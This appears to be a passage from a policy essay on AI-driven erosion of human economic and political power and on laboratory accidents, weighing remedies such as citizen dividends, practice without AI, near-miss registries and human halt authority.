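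Experiments with AI-assisted democracy have gone better. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a language model write statements that summed up a group's shared position on a political question. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. This shows that AI can help people agree, but the experiment could not test whether a government would still have to listen to them.

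Alaska is a partial test of sharing wealth that does not come from work. It has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised larger payments. Alaskans could respond because they still had political power, so the case is evidence for taxing AI companies and paying citizens only as long as elections still matter.

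A more optimistic view is that people who owned land, businesses and shares would not need their labour to protect them. Many retired people already live well without working, under laws that protect them from others who are collectively far stronger. But courts would have to keep enforcing those laws, and human owners might gradually lose their share of the economy to AI systems that invest better. People who own nothing would not have this protection even at the start.

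Because researchers know little about these remedies, a first grant to counter drift might be worth more for what they learned from it than for the harm it prevented directly. For example, a government could pay a few welfare offices to practise deciding claims without AI and compare them after five years with offices that did not. The trial would cost little and could show whether regular practice preserves people's skills.

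### Measures that serve both ends

Some precautions would reduce both dangers, because both get worse when people stop noticing what a system does or can no longer take over from it.

| Measure | Effect on accidents | Effect on drift | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Staff can take over when a laboratory's software fails | Officials can take decisions back | Pilots practise manual flying; no known trial in laboratories or ministries |
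| A registry of near misses that records AI's part in them | Reveals weakened safeguards before an escape | Shows where people have stopped checking AI | Works in aviation; GovAI's version is only a proposal |
| A named person who can halt automated work | Stops a fault from repeating | Keeps one decision in human hands | Reviews of human oversight are discouraging |
| Emergency powers that expire unless parliament renews them | None directly | Makes it harder for leaders to keep powers gained in a pandemic | Many countries used them during Covid-19, with mixed results |
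| Faster tests and vaccines | Limit the spread of an escaped pathogen | Shorten the emergency in which people might hand more work to AI | Strong for limiting disease; the effect on drift is a guess |

Many measures address only one of the two dangers. A registry of laboratory incidents would not help workers who lose their wages to AI, and a tax on AI companies would not make laboratories safer. Other measures reduce one danger but worsen the other. Handing all laboratory monitoring to AI, for example, might prevent accidents, but laboratories would lose the staff who could take over from it. A government could limit that harm by having technicians run each laboratory by hand for a few days a year, starting with work that involves no dangerous organisms.
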